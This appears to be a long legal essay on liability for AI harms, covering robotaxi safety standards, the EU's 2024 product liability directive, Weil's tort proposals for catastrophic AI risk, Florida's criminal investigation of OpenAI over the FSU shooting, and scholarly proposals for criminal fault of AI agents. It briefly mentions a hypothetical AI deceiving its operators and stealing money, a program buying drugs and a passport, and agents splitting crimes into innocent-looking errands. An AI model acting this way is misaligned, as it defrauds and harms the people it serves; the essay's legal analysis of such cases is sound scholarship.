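One argument for holding automated cars to a higher standard than human drivers is that the same software error can recur across a whole fleet. A driver who misreads a closed ramp affects one car once, but if the software misreads it, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake at the next such ramp, as Waymo's recall of nearly 4,000 cars suggests. A faulty update could also cause many crashes on the same day. An average crash rate calculated from years without such a failure doesn't reflect that risk.

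Companies also have more control over their mistakes than drivers do. The law is fairly lenient towards a driver who has one second to react, partly because people can't pay perfect attention however hard they try. An engineer can spend months on the same situation, simulate it thousands of times and correct the software in every car at once. Rules that excuse a momentary lapse make little sense for a decision that a company made over several weeks with the data available.

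But a penalty that delays a safer system also leads to deaths. In the example, each year the fleet is delayed means 12 deaths instead of six, if human drivers cover the same billion miles. If the company uses one year's delay to halve the fleet's death rate again, to three per billion miles, the delay adds six deaths and then prevents three a year, so the two are equal after two years. But if the company could have made the same improvement while the cars were on the road, the delay saves nobody. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which modelled early and late launches under several assumptions and found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm.

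The argument for launching robotaxis quickly depends on their replacing human driving. Some rides will replace a bus journey or a walk, and cheap rides may lead people to travel more. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 percent before crashes increased. The threshold is in fact higher, because a car with an 80 percent lower crash rate would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before crashes increased. For the example's fleet, which is twice as safe as human drivers, the figure is two miles. A launch that goes wrong can also delay other companies' launches, as the suspension and closure of Cruise's service shows.

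These arguments mostly concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The case for strictness is most convincing when a company already knows about a flaw, because fixing it rarely requires taking safer cars off the road. Demanding near perfection before launch would leave people with human drivers for longer, so the case for leniency is most convincing for that decision. A court could punish a slow recall severely without treating every predictable death as a crime. Flaws that a company would have found with more testing are the difficult cases, because more testing delays the launch.

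### Paying for deaths without proving fault

Civil law can avoid much of this dispute by making the company pay whether or not it was careless. If the operator had to pay $13 million for each of the six deaths, that would come to $78 million per billion miles, or about 8 cents a mile, which is small compared with a taxi fare. The operator would have a reason to make every fix that costs less than the damages it avoids, and no jury would have to check its calculations. It would also have a reason to look for flaws it did not yet know about, which negligence law encourages only if a claimant can prove what a reasonable company would have found.

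The main objection is that human drivers do not pay on the same terms. They are usually liable only if they were negligent, and California requires them to carry only $30,000 of insurance for a death. Charging driverless fleets more per death than human drivers could slow the switch to safer cars, though probably not by much at 8 cents a mile. Lawmakers could remove the imbalance by making human drivers strictly liable too. Germany comes close to this by requiring a vehicle's keeper to compensate people the vehicle injures, up to a statutory limit, without proof of fault.

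American product liability does not go as far as the 8-cent example, because the family must still prove a defect. For a design defect, many courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost. That test is close to the Hand formula, so the claimant may still have to argue about reasonableness, though of the product rather than the company.

### The European Union's product liability rules

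The European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products with software in mind. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Some summaries, including one by Product Law Perspective (2026), give the start date as a day later, because the original text said "after 9 December". The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date in that phrase to 8 December. Member states must have their own laws in place by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

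Under the directive, software is a product whether or not it comes inside a machine, and a company that develops it is a manufacturer. The preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers too. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data.

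A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". Courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after its release, any recall, and how people can be expected to use it. They can't call a product defective just because a better version came out later, so releasing an improved driving system is not an admission that the old one was unsafe. The directive does not specify whether people are entitled to expect a car that drives better than a human. If they are entitled to expect only a car that drives as well as a human, a fleet's overall record might help the manufacturer. But a court could still find the product defective because of one dangerous flaw, even if the fleet is safer than human drivers on average.

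Suppose an automated car sold in 2027 drives into roadworks in Lyon and kills a worker. Her family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, which would normally require a close study of the software. The directive helps them in several ways:

- If they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in a form they can understand. If it refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective.
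- The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction killed her.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the death if the death is of a kind typical of such a defect.
- If the technical evidence is still too difficult for them, they need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption, or escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It normally has a defence if the defect appeared after the sale, unless the defect came from software under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. The managers in the leather spray case faced prison for reacting too slowly to reports, but under the directive the manufacturer has to pay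 for such a delay even if no single manager was to blame.

Someone else's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the victim's own fault can. Under this rule, the plaintiffs in the Benavides case could have recovered their full compensation from Tesla instead of a third of it, and Tesla would have had to pursue the driver for his share. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

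Cars sold before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software. Product Law Perspective notes that a later substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new directive. Carmakers change their driving software several times a year, so courts will probably have to decide how large an update has to be to have that effect.

The European Commission planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. Its 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The product directive fills only part of the gap because it mostly covers manufacturers and physical harm.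 A patient who wants to sue a hospital for using a sound AI system carelessly, or a person who loses a job because of a biased one, still has to rely on national law and whatever evidence that law lets them obtain.

### Weil's proposal for harms too large to compensate

Driverless cars suit civil liability unusually well. They crash often enough for the risk to be priced, a company can pay for each crash, and it is usually clear whose car was involved. By contrast, the law professor Gabriel Weil is concerned with AI harms that might happen only once and leave no company able to pay, or nobody alive to sue.

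The first part of Weil's proposal is strict liability. People who carry on activities the law calls abnormally dangerous must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He would apply the same rule to training and releasing advanced AI systems that their developers cannot reliably predict or control. Without strict liability, he argues, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and American courts do not accept a decision not to build the system as such a precaution.

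This rule covers only activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even when everyone takes care. A robotaxi fleet with Waymo's safety record would be unlikely to qualify. Frontier AI might, if a court accepted that it is dangerous enough. Chatbot use is now common, but only a few companies train the most capable models.

The second part deals with harms that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer article, Weil proposes punitive damages that "pull forward" the cost of a possible catastrophe. When an AI system causes a smaller harm, the developer would also pay for the catastrophe it had risked.

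Suppose a company releases a system with a 1 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident and a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $500,000 for the accident and $10 million for the catastrophe. Ordinary liability gives the company reason to spend at most $500,000 on prevention, because after a catastrophe it would be bankrupt or gone, and unable to pay. To make the company account for the other $10 million, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the accident happened ($10 million divided by 1 percent). The company's expected liability would then be $10.5 million, equal to the full expected harm.

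Weil would award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. A court might award them when an AI system deceives its operators and steals money, if better control of the system would have reduced the risk of both the theft and the catastrophe. It might refuse them when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because correcting the chatbot's medical knowledge would do little to prevent a different kind of disaster.

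Weil's proposal would require changes to existing law. Courts would have to award punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened. He thinks courts have the power to make both changes but that legislatures are more likely to do it. Even a statute might not be enough, because the punitive damages in the example are 20 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more will satisfy the Constitution. A jury would also need some basis for the figure of one in a million. Experts' estimates of such risks differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and the award would vary in the same proportion.

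The third part of Weil's proposal is compulsory insurance, which would increase with a system's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a system would not be allowed to train or release it. The decision would then involve an insurer with money at stake and less enthusiasm for the product. But California, where many AI companies are based, bans insuring punitive damages. Unless it lifted that ban, an insurer there would price only ordinary accidents and could ignore the catastrophic risk that the punitive damages represent.

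Readers of Weil's summary raised a more basic objection: the scheme depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a dangerous system is likely to cause no harm before it causes a disaster, courts would have no earlier case in which to award the damages. Weil agreed that his framework would not work well in that situation, and said he was not sure that any politically realistic policy would. He also conceded that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large risk. His answer is to set higher damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention would most reduce the large risk, but courts would need a good understanding of AI systems to identify them.

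Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see civil liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, because developers put other people at risk without bearing the cost. He has a point where the developer knows more than any regulator about how to make its system safer, because liability lets the developer choose the precautions. Regulation works better for harms that nobody could pay for, because a regulator can refuse permission in advance. Weil's insurance requirement would give insurers much the same power, so the two sides are closer on the worst risks than they first appear.

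## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounded six other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because the student accused of the shooting, Phoenix Ikner, had asked the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, questions about it. The shooting was deliberate, but nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted anyone to die. Prosecutors therefore face much the same problem as they would after a fatal crash, which is deciding whether a company can have a criminal state of mind about what its software did or wrote. Ramsden and Loring (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, call the investigation one of the first public attempts by a US state to explore an AI developer's criminal liability for a user's violence.

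### The logs, the subpoenas and OpenAI's reply

Prosecutors say that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions about guns and ammunition and about when the campus would be busy. Court filings in his case list more than 200 AI messages as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. The public has seen mostly extracts chosen by people who blame OpenAI. The order of the messages matters because an otherwise innocent question about when a student union is busy becomes alarming if it comes right after one about ammunition.

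The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. Prosecutors also asked for organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT employees on three dates, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, published by the Florida Attorney General's Office. Uthmeier said he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and acknowledged he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable. The published list covers little about ChatGPT's design, and includes no safety tests or records of how staff decided how ChatGPT should handle questions about weapons.

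OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible. Its spokesperson said the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could have found online and did not encourage illegal activity. The spokesperson also said the company contacted the police about the account after the shooting. The fact that the information was public is a weak defence to a charge of helping, since a person can help a robber by reading him a public timetable. It is a better argument against causation, because Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere.

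### If ChatGPT were a person

Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out. The standard jury instruction, quoted by the Florida District Court of Appeal in *Hayes v. State* (2013), requires that the helper had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was meant to help or encourage the crime and did so.

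If a shop assistant had answered Ikner's question about ammunition and a receptionist had told him when the student union was busy, neither would be guilty of anything, because neither knew what he was planning. One person who answered all his questions would probably have guessed his plan, and a prosecutor might well charge that person.

Even knowing about a customer's crime is not always enough to make a supplier criminally liable. The Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* applies *People v. Lauria* (1967) to chatbots. In that case, a California court refused to let prosecutors try a man who ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court left open whether knowledge could be enough for a more serious crime. A jury would probably infer that someone who knowingly advised a mass murderer wanted the murders to happen.

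Uthmeier's claim is therefore plausible only if the imagined person understood what Ikner intended. Imagining a person in ChatGPT's place assumes the understanding and intention that prosecutors would have to prove. It also doesn't establish that OpenAI committed a crime, because a company commits crimes through its employees and ChatGPT is not an employee. Scholars have proposed ways to attribute mental states to AI systems, but no Florida court is known to have adopted any of them.

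### What OpenAI's staff knew and what its policies were for

Without that comparison, prosecutors would have to show that someone on OpenAI's staff had the intention. No employee is known to have read Ikner's conversations before the shooting.

In a later case, OpenAI employees did have reason to fear violence. An attacker killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account, and staff were alarmed enough to consider telling the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Michigan Public. The company banned the account but did not report it, and the suspect opened another. Banning a user is hard to reconcile with wanting the user's attack to succeed, and failing to call the police isn't normally aiding a crime. What the staff knew would be much more useful to a prosecutor trying to prove negligence.

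A company's policies can show a criminal purpose if it built its business around serving criminals. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two federal prosecutions. Staff at the advertising site Backpage rewrote prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and several executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping for online pharmacies after officials warned it that their sales were illegal, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

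OpenAI looks more like FedEx, because it offers one general-purpose service to hundreds of millions of people. ChatGPT tailored its replies to Ikner, as Backpage tailored its help to advertisers, but Backpage's employees did the tailoring themselves and knew what it was for. Proof that someone at OpenAI had loosened the safeguards to help violent users would satisfy Florida's test, but nobody has alleged that. In its own lawsuit, the state accuses the company of putting profit and market share ahead of safety, which would explain carelessness but not an intent to help someone commit murder.

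The publisher in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) came closer to meeting the test. A federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue it over a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and its terms forbid using ChatGPT to plan violence.

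### Manslaughter by culpable negligence

Manslaughter is a more realistic charge, because one form of it does not require intent to harm. The Florida Supreme Court (2010) listed three forms in a model jury instruction. Two require intention, and the third is a death caused by the defendant's "culpable negligence". The version of the instruction in Law of Self Defense's *FL Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases 7.7* (2018) requires the defendant to have shown "utter disregard for the safety of others" by doing something that they knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. Legal experts told AFP in The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) that they also thought negligence or recklessness the most plausible basis for a charge, and that such charges are often misdemeanours. Manslaughter in Florida, however, is a felony that carries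 up to 15 years in prison.

Because the standard includes "should have known", prosecutors would not have to find an employee who recognised the danger. They would have much more trouble with the word "likely". OpenAI could predict that a few of its users would plan violence, much as a robotaxi operator can predict deaths, but the chance that any one conversation would end in a killing was tiny. Prosecutors would do better to define the conduct narrowly, as letting ChatGPT keep answering a user who combined questions about guns, crowds and school shootings. Such users are rare, and answering one of them is far riskier than answering a typical user.

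Prosecutors would also have to show what OpenAI knew, or should have known, by 17 April 2025. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's civil suit, lists many killings and suicides linked to ChatGPT, but most happened after that date. The clearest earlier example is Matthew Livelsberger's attack outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, which he used ChatGPT to help plan. The defendant in *People v. Knoller* (2007), a Californian case that Just Security treats as a guide to how bad the facts must be, had far more warning than one incident. Marjorie Knoller's dogs had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them, before they killed a neighbour.

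Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a compelling case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk but did not take it seriously enough. Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, so such documents may exist. But a warning that teenagers were becoming dependent on ChatGPT would do little to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk from gunmen. The subpoenas also cover policies from the year after the shooting. Those could show that a safeguard was feasible, but not that OpenAI had known it was needed.

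#### Causation through the gunman's choice

The gunman's decision to kill came between ChatGPT's replies and the deaths. Courts have traditionally held that another person's free and deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but some now ask whether the crime was foreseeable. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son killed four students with a gun they had bought for him. An appeal court had let the case go to trial because a jury could find the shooting foreseeable. On the morning of the attack, the school showed the parents a violent drawing by their son, and they did not take him home.

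The Crumbleys knew their son, whereas no employee of OpenAI seems to have known anything about Ikner. The company had his messages on its servers, so a prosecutor could argue that it should have known what they contained. A court that accepted that argument would in effect require OpenAI to monitor its users' conversations for signs of violence. Software can do some of that, as the British Columbia case shows, but many users would object to the loss of privacy, and the software would also flag harmless users, such as novelists and worried parents.

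Even if the deaths were foreseeable, prosecutors would normally also have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Morales and Chabba would have lived without ChatGPT's replies. Ikner already knew the campus, and investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The state's best argument would be that he chose the hour of the attack on ChatGPT's advice, if the logs show this. The French appeal court that convicted Airbus and Air France required only that the companies had certainly contributed to the situation that led to the deaths. Florida's prosecutors could meet that test much more easily.

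### The civil suits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state accuses Altman personally of "utter disregard for the risk to human life", which is close to the wording of the manslaughter instruction. Because the suit is civil, the state does not have to prove this beyond a reasonable doubt.

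| Claim | State of mind required | Required link to the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Murder, by aiding the gunman | Conscious intent that the killings happen | Words or acts that were meant to help and did |
| Manslaughter | Culpable negligence | Caused the deaths |
| Negligence | Failure to take reasonable care | Caused the deaths, on the balance of probabilities |
| Strict product liability | None | A defect caused the deaths, on the balance of probabilities |
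| Deceptive trade practices | None for an injunction; for penalties, the company knew or should have known that the practice was unfair or deceptive | None |

The deceptive practices claim is probably the easiest for the state to win, because it concerns what OpenAI told consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Florida could win it even if ChatGPT made no difference to the shooting. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and aided suicide and violence. OpenAI said in April, in a statement quoted by Michigan Public, that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). No ruling on the request is known.

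Bereaved families who sue OpenAI have to prove its link to the death, which the state can partly avoid doing. The widow of one of the men killed in the Florida State shooting sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, and Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In California, the family of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT contributed to her murder by her son, and the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine are suing over his suicide. More than a dozen private suits are pending against the company. When AFP looked at such cases in May, none had produced a judgment against an AI company, and none is known to have done so since.

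Families who rely on strict liability must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted that argument in a suit against another company, Character.AI, over a teenager's suicide, but only for claims about the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled. The distinction could matter a good deal in the Florida State cases, because failing to recognise a dangerous conversation looks like a design defect, while a factual answer about ammunition looks more like information, which courts have been reluctant to treat as a product.

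The gunman's crime is a smaller obstacle in a civil case, because a negligent defendant can be liable for a crime it should have foreseen. The gunman's share of the fault might not reduce the damages either. In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court held that businesses whose negligence had contributed to a shooting in a shop's car park could not reduce what they owed by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. Legislators have since changed the rule for some property owners. If it still applies to companies like OpenAI, OpenAI could owe a family its full losses, whereas the Florida jury that blamed Tesla for Naibel Benavides Leon's death made Tesla pay only a third.

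### No charge so far

By early December 2026, prosecutors were not known to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees, or to have closed the investigation. *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that it was still under way on 8 September. That day Uthmeier proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. He wants to hold companies to account for how they design and control the technology, according to *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026).

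The proposal suggests that Uthmeier doubts whether existing law is enough. Its effect would depend on the mental state that legislators required. Little would change if they required intent, but if they required no mental state at all, OpenAI could be guilty whenever a user got around careful safeguards. The new law could not apply to a shooting in 2025 because criminal laws cannot punish earlier conduct. For the same reason, Indiana could not try Ford for designing the Pinto, which it had done before the state's law changed.

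Ikner has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, according to WTOP's *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* reports that the trial, first set for November 2025 and then October 2026, is now due to begin on 8 June 2027, partly because his lawyers are still examining his mental state. They could use the attorney general's statements about ChatGPT to argue for a lighter sentence. If they show that he was seriously mentally ill, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that his free choice broke the chain of causation.

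## Proposals to apply criminal fault to AI systems

Like Florida's attorney general, some legal scholars think criminal law needs new rules for AI. They have made several proposals, which differ over whom to convict and what a prosecutor should have to prove. To make the differences clear, this section applies each proposal to the same hypothetical death.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to adjust patients' drug doses. The agent raises a woman's dose of a blood thinner too far, and she bleeds to death. No doctor checked the change, because the hospital lets the agent act alone at night. The company that sold the agent had tested it 10,000 times. A test engineer had recorded two similar overdoses that nobody could explain, and a product manager had read the results and approved the release anyway.

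### Where negligence breaks down

Under the Model Penal Code, the product manager is the most likely defendant. A prosecutor could argue that the manager was reckless because the manager knew about the two overdoses, but would have to show that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. Even a rate of one overdose in 5,000 runs would mean two overdoses a day if the vendor supplies 50 hospitals and each makes 200 dose changes a day, although nurses might catch most of them. The defence might answer that doctors make the same mistake five times in 10,000, so patients are safer with the agent. That is a good answer unless a cheap fix, such as a fixed upper limit on doses, would have prevented both errors.

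The case is harder if the tests found nothing. Criminal lawyers who study AI use the term "negligence failures" for harms where applying the usual elements of negligence identifies no one who deserves blame. The system learns from data instead of following a rule that engineers wrote for every dose. It sometimes keeps learning after its release, and may produce results that its designers cannot explain. The designers can foresee that something might go wrong, but not this overdose. If that vague awareness were enough for guilt, almost any mechanical failure would be a crime. A nurse who supervises hundreds of automatic changes a night has little real control over any of them. If one firm labelled the data, another trained the model and a third set the dose rules, each may have made only a small mistake.

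Opaque software does not always cause these difficulties. A vendor that has seen two overdoses can know that its software is dangerous without knowing what caused them, just as a driver can know that faulty brakes are dangerous without understanding hydraulics. Even a clean test leaves some risk. If 10,000 runs produce no overdoses, the vendor can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about three in 10,000, which could still mean three overdoses a day across its hospitals.

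Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend made a similar point in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016). They thought that anyone who lets a self-teaching robot deal with people can foresee that it might get out of control, and that this alone could support a charge of negligence. But they argued for limiting criminal liability to operators who fail to take reasonable measures to control the danger, on grounds close to the German doctrine of permissible risk. Under this approach, a vendor that had tested thoroughly and installed a dose limit would commit no crime, even if a patient died.

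The table shows how six other approaches would treat the overdose.

| Approach | Possible defendant | Fault required | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the AI | The agent | Depends on the version; possibly none | The agent caused the death, plus any required fault |
| Objective standards | Hospital or vendor | Lack of reasonable care | Reasonable design or supervision would have reduced the risk |
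| Extended corporate mind | Hospital or vendor | The offence's usual mental state, found partly in software | The company relied on software that held the relevant information |
| Inference from goals and design | Whoever shaped the dangerous feature | The offence's usual mental state, inferred from the system | What the agent pursued, predicted and guarded against, and who chose this |
| Strict liability offences | Hospital or vendor | None | The harm is of a kind the offence covers, and the defendant's system caused it |
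| Duty modelled on workplace safety | The company best placed to prevent the harm | None, but reasonable precautions are a defence | An apparent breach of the duty |

### Punishing the AI itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) ask whether a court could convict an AI. They use the example of Random Darknet Shopper, a program that in 2015 had $100 in bitcoin a week to spend online for an art exhibition. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and eventually returned everything except the Ecstasy.

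Abbott and Sarch are most interested in what they call "Hard AI Crime", where a machine does something that would be criminal for a person and no identifiable person is culpable. The overdose might qualify if the tests had found no problems and the hospital had been careful. They argue that convicting the agent would not be absurd, since courts already convict companies. A court could attribute the developers' fault to the agent, apply strict liability, or look for fault in how the agent processed information. The punishment might be deactivation or reprogramming. A conviction could deter developers and express society's condemnation of the death.

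They still reject convicting an AI, because it would need some form of legal personality, which might encourage people to treat it as human and could lead to it acquiring rights. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that Idaho and Utah have already ruled out AI personhood by statute. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that older non-human legal persons, from companies to Hindu idols, act through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

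In the hospital case, convicting the agent would achieve very little. A regulator could quickly have it switched off without a trial, and the vendor might welcome a verdict against its software.

Abbott and Sarch prefer to make a "Responsible Person" answerable for each AI. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier, which could be a company. Legislators would give the Responsible Person duties of supervision and care, and make it a crime to breach them negligently or recklessly. The vendor might then be guilty of failing to investigate two unexplained overdoses. The prosecutor would have to prove that this failure was unreasonable, but not that the agent had a guilty mind.

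### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the premise that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with software. To prevent this, they propose that the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and that it hold the people who design, maintain and use the programs to objective standards.

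The hospital would have to take the same care as if a human pharmacist had set the dose, and it might have failed to by letting the agent act alone at night. A court would judge the vendor much as it judges the maker of a defective product, without requiring proof of what the product manager was thinking. A dose limit would probably have been worth its cost.

A reasonableness standard works well for compensation, but Ayres and Balkin would also apply it to those responsible for an AI program where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human. Applied literally to homicide, this would allow a manslaughter conviction for ordinary carelessness when software set a fatal dose, while a pharmacist who made the same mistake by hand could be convicted only if reckless.

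Their justification is that subjective standards protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making threats had some awareness that the statements were threatening, partly so that fear of prosecution would not silence lawful speech. Software has no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of such a standard. But the defendant in a criminal trial would be a company or a person, and a product manager facing prison does have liberty to lose. The detailed examples Ayres and Balkin give are defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money.

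### Software as part of a company's mind

As software takes over decisions from a company's employees, fewer employees may know anything that could make the company guilty. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), a summary of his own work, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis warns that automation will increasingly give companies immunity unless the law changes.

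In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis borrows an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can include things outside the brain. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. If the notebook contains a museum's address, they say Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. Diamantis would similarly treat the algorithms a company uses to think as part of the company's mind. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis argues that an algorithm's conduct can count as the company's own because the company controls it and benefits from it, which are also reasons for holding companies responsible for their employees.

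On this view, the hospital gave the overdose. Whether it did so recklessly depends on what the agent's records contained. If the agent had calculated a high risk of bleeding and raised the dose anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the hospital knew of the risk. If the agent had wrongly calculated that the dose was safe, the hospital was only mistaken. The proposal therefore suits price-fixing or fraud better than accidents, because in price-fixing or fraud the software may process the information that makes the conduct wrong, while in accidents it has usually missed something.

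It could be more useful in a case against the vendor. If the test engineer had entered the two overdoses in a database that no manager ever opened, the database might still count as part of what the company knew. American courts have disagreed about whether to combine the knowledge of several employees, and this would go further by including knowledge that no employee had in mind. That seems fair if the vendor relied on the database to decide when to release software, but less fair if the entry was one of a million that nobody used. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal metrics for corporate knowledge that auditors and courts could use on such questions.

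### Inferring fault from goals and design

Another group of proposals treats the AI system as evidence about the people who built and used it. Mukherjee and Chang would have a court treat the goals the system pursued as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of how developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users influenced the outcome, and use it to divide responsibility among them.

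In the hospital case, investigators might find that the vendor had rewarded the agent during training for bringing blood tests into the target range quickly, with only a small penalty for overshooting, and that the agent had estimated a 3 percent chance of serious bleeding. If they also found that the hospital had turned off a dose limit the vendor offered, much of the blame would shift to the hospital. If the vendor had never built a limit, the training rewards and the agent's estimate would count against the vendor.

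This would give jurors much better evidence than an engineer's recollection, but a system's prediction does not prove that a person foresaw the risk. The 3 percent estimate proves that the vendor could have programmed the agent to stop and ask a doctor, but not that anyone at the vendor or the hospital knew about this patient's risk. The method is therefore more useful for proving negligence than recklessness. The five case studies in *Operational Agency* range from a car collision to an algorithmic cartel, but none concerns a homicide prosecution.

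In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also want to attribute AI conduct to people and companies without making the AI a legal person. They propose factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and apply them to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a score for how intentional a system's behaviour looks. Evaluators give the system 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities (purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence) and take the average. If the hospital's agent scored 4, 3, 4, 2 and 2, its average would be 3.0, which is level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. If a pharmacist had to approve each change, its score for volition might fall to 1, and the average to 2.4, or level 2. The hospital could therefore choose how independently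 the agent behaved. Chiappetta and Mahari intend the score as a guide to how much supervision a system needs, not as a test of guilt, and acknowledge that nobody has validated it. But prosecutors could still cite it against a hospital that ran a level 3 agent with no supervision.

### Offences that require no fault

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) is mainly about AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people. Agents can already advertise for human help on a platform called RentAHuman. One advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could divide a crime into errands that look just as innocent, so that nobody who carried them out had a guilty mind.

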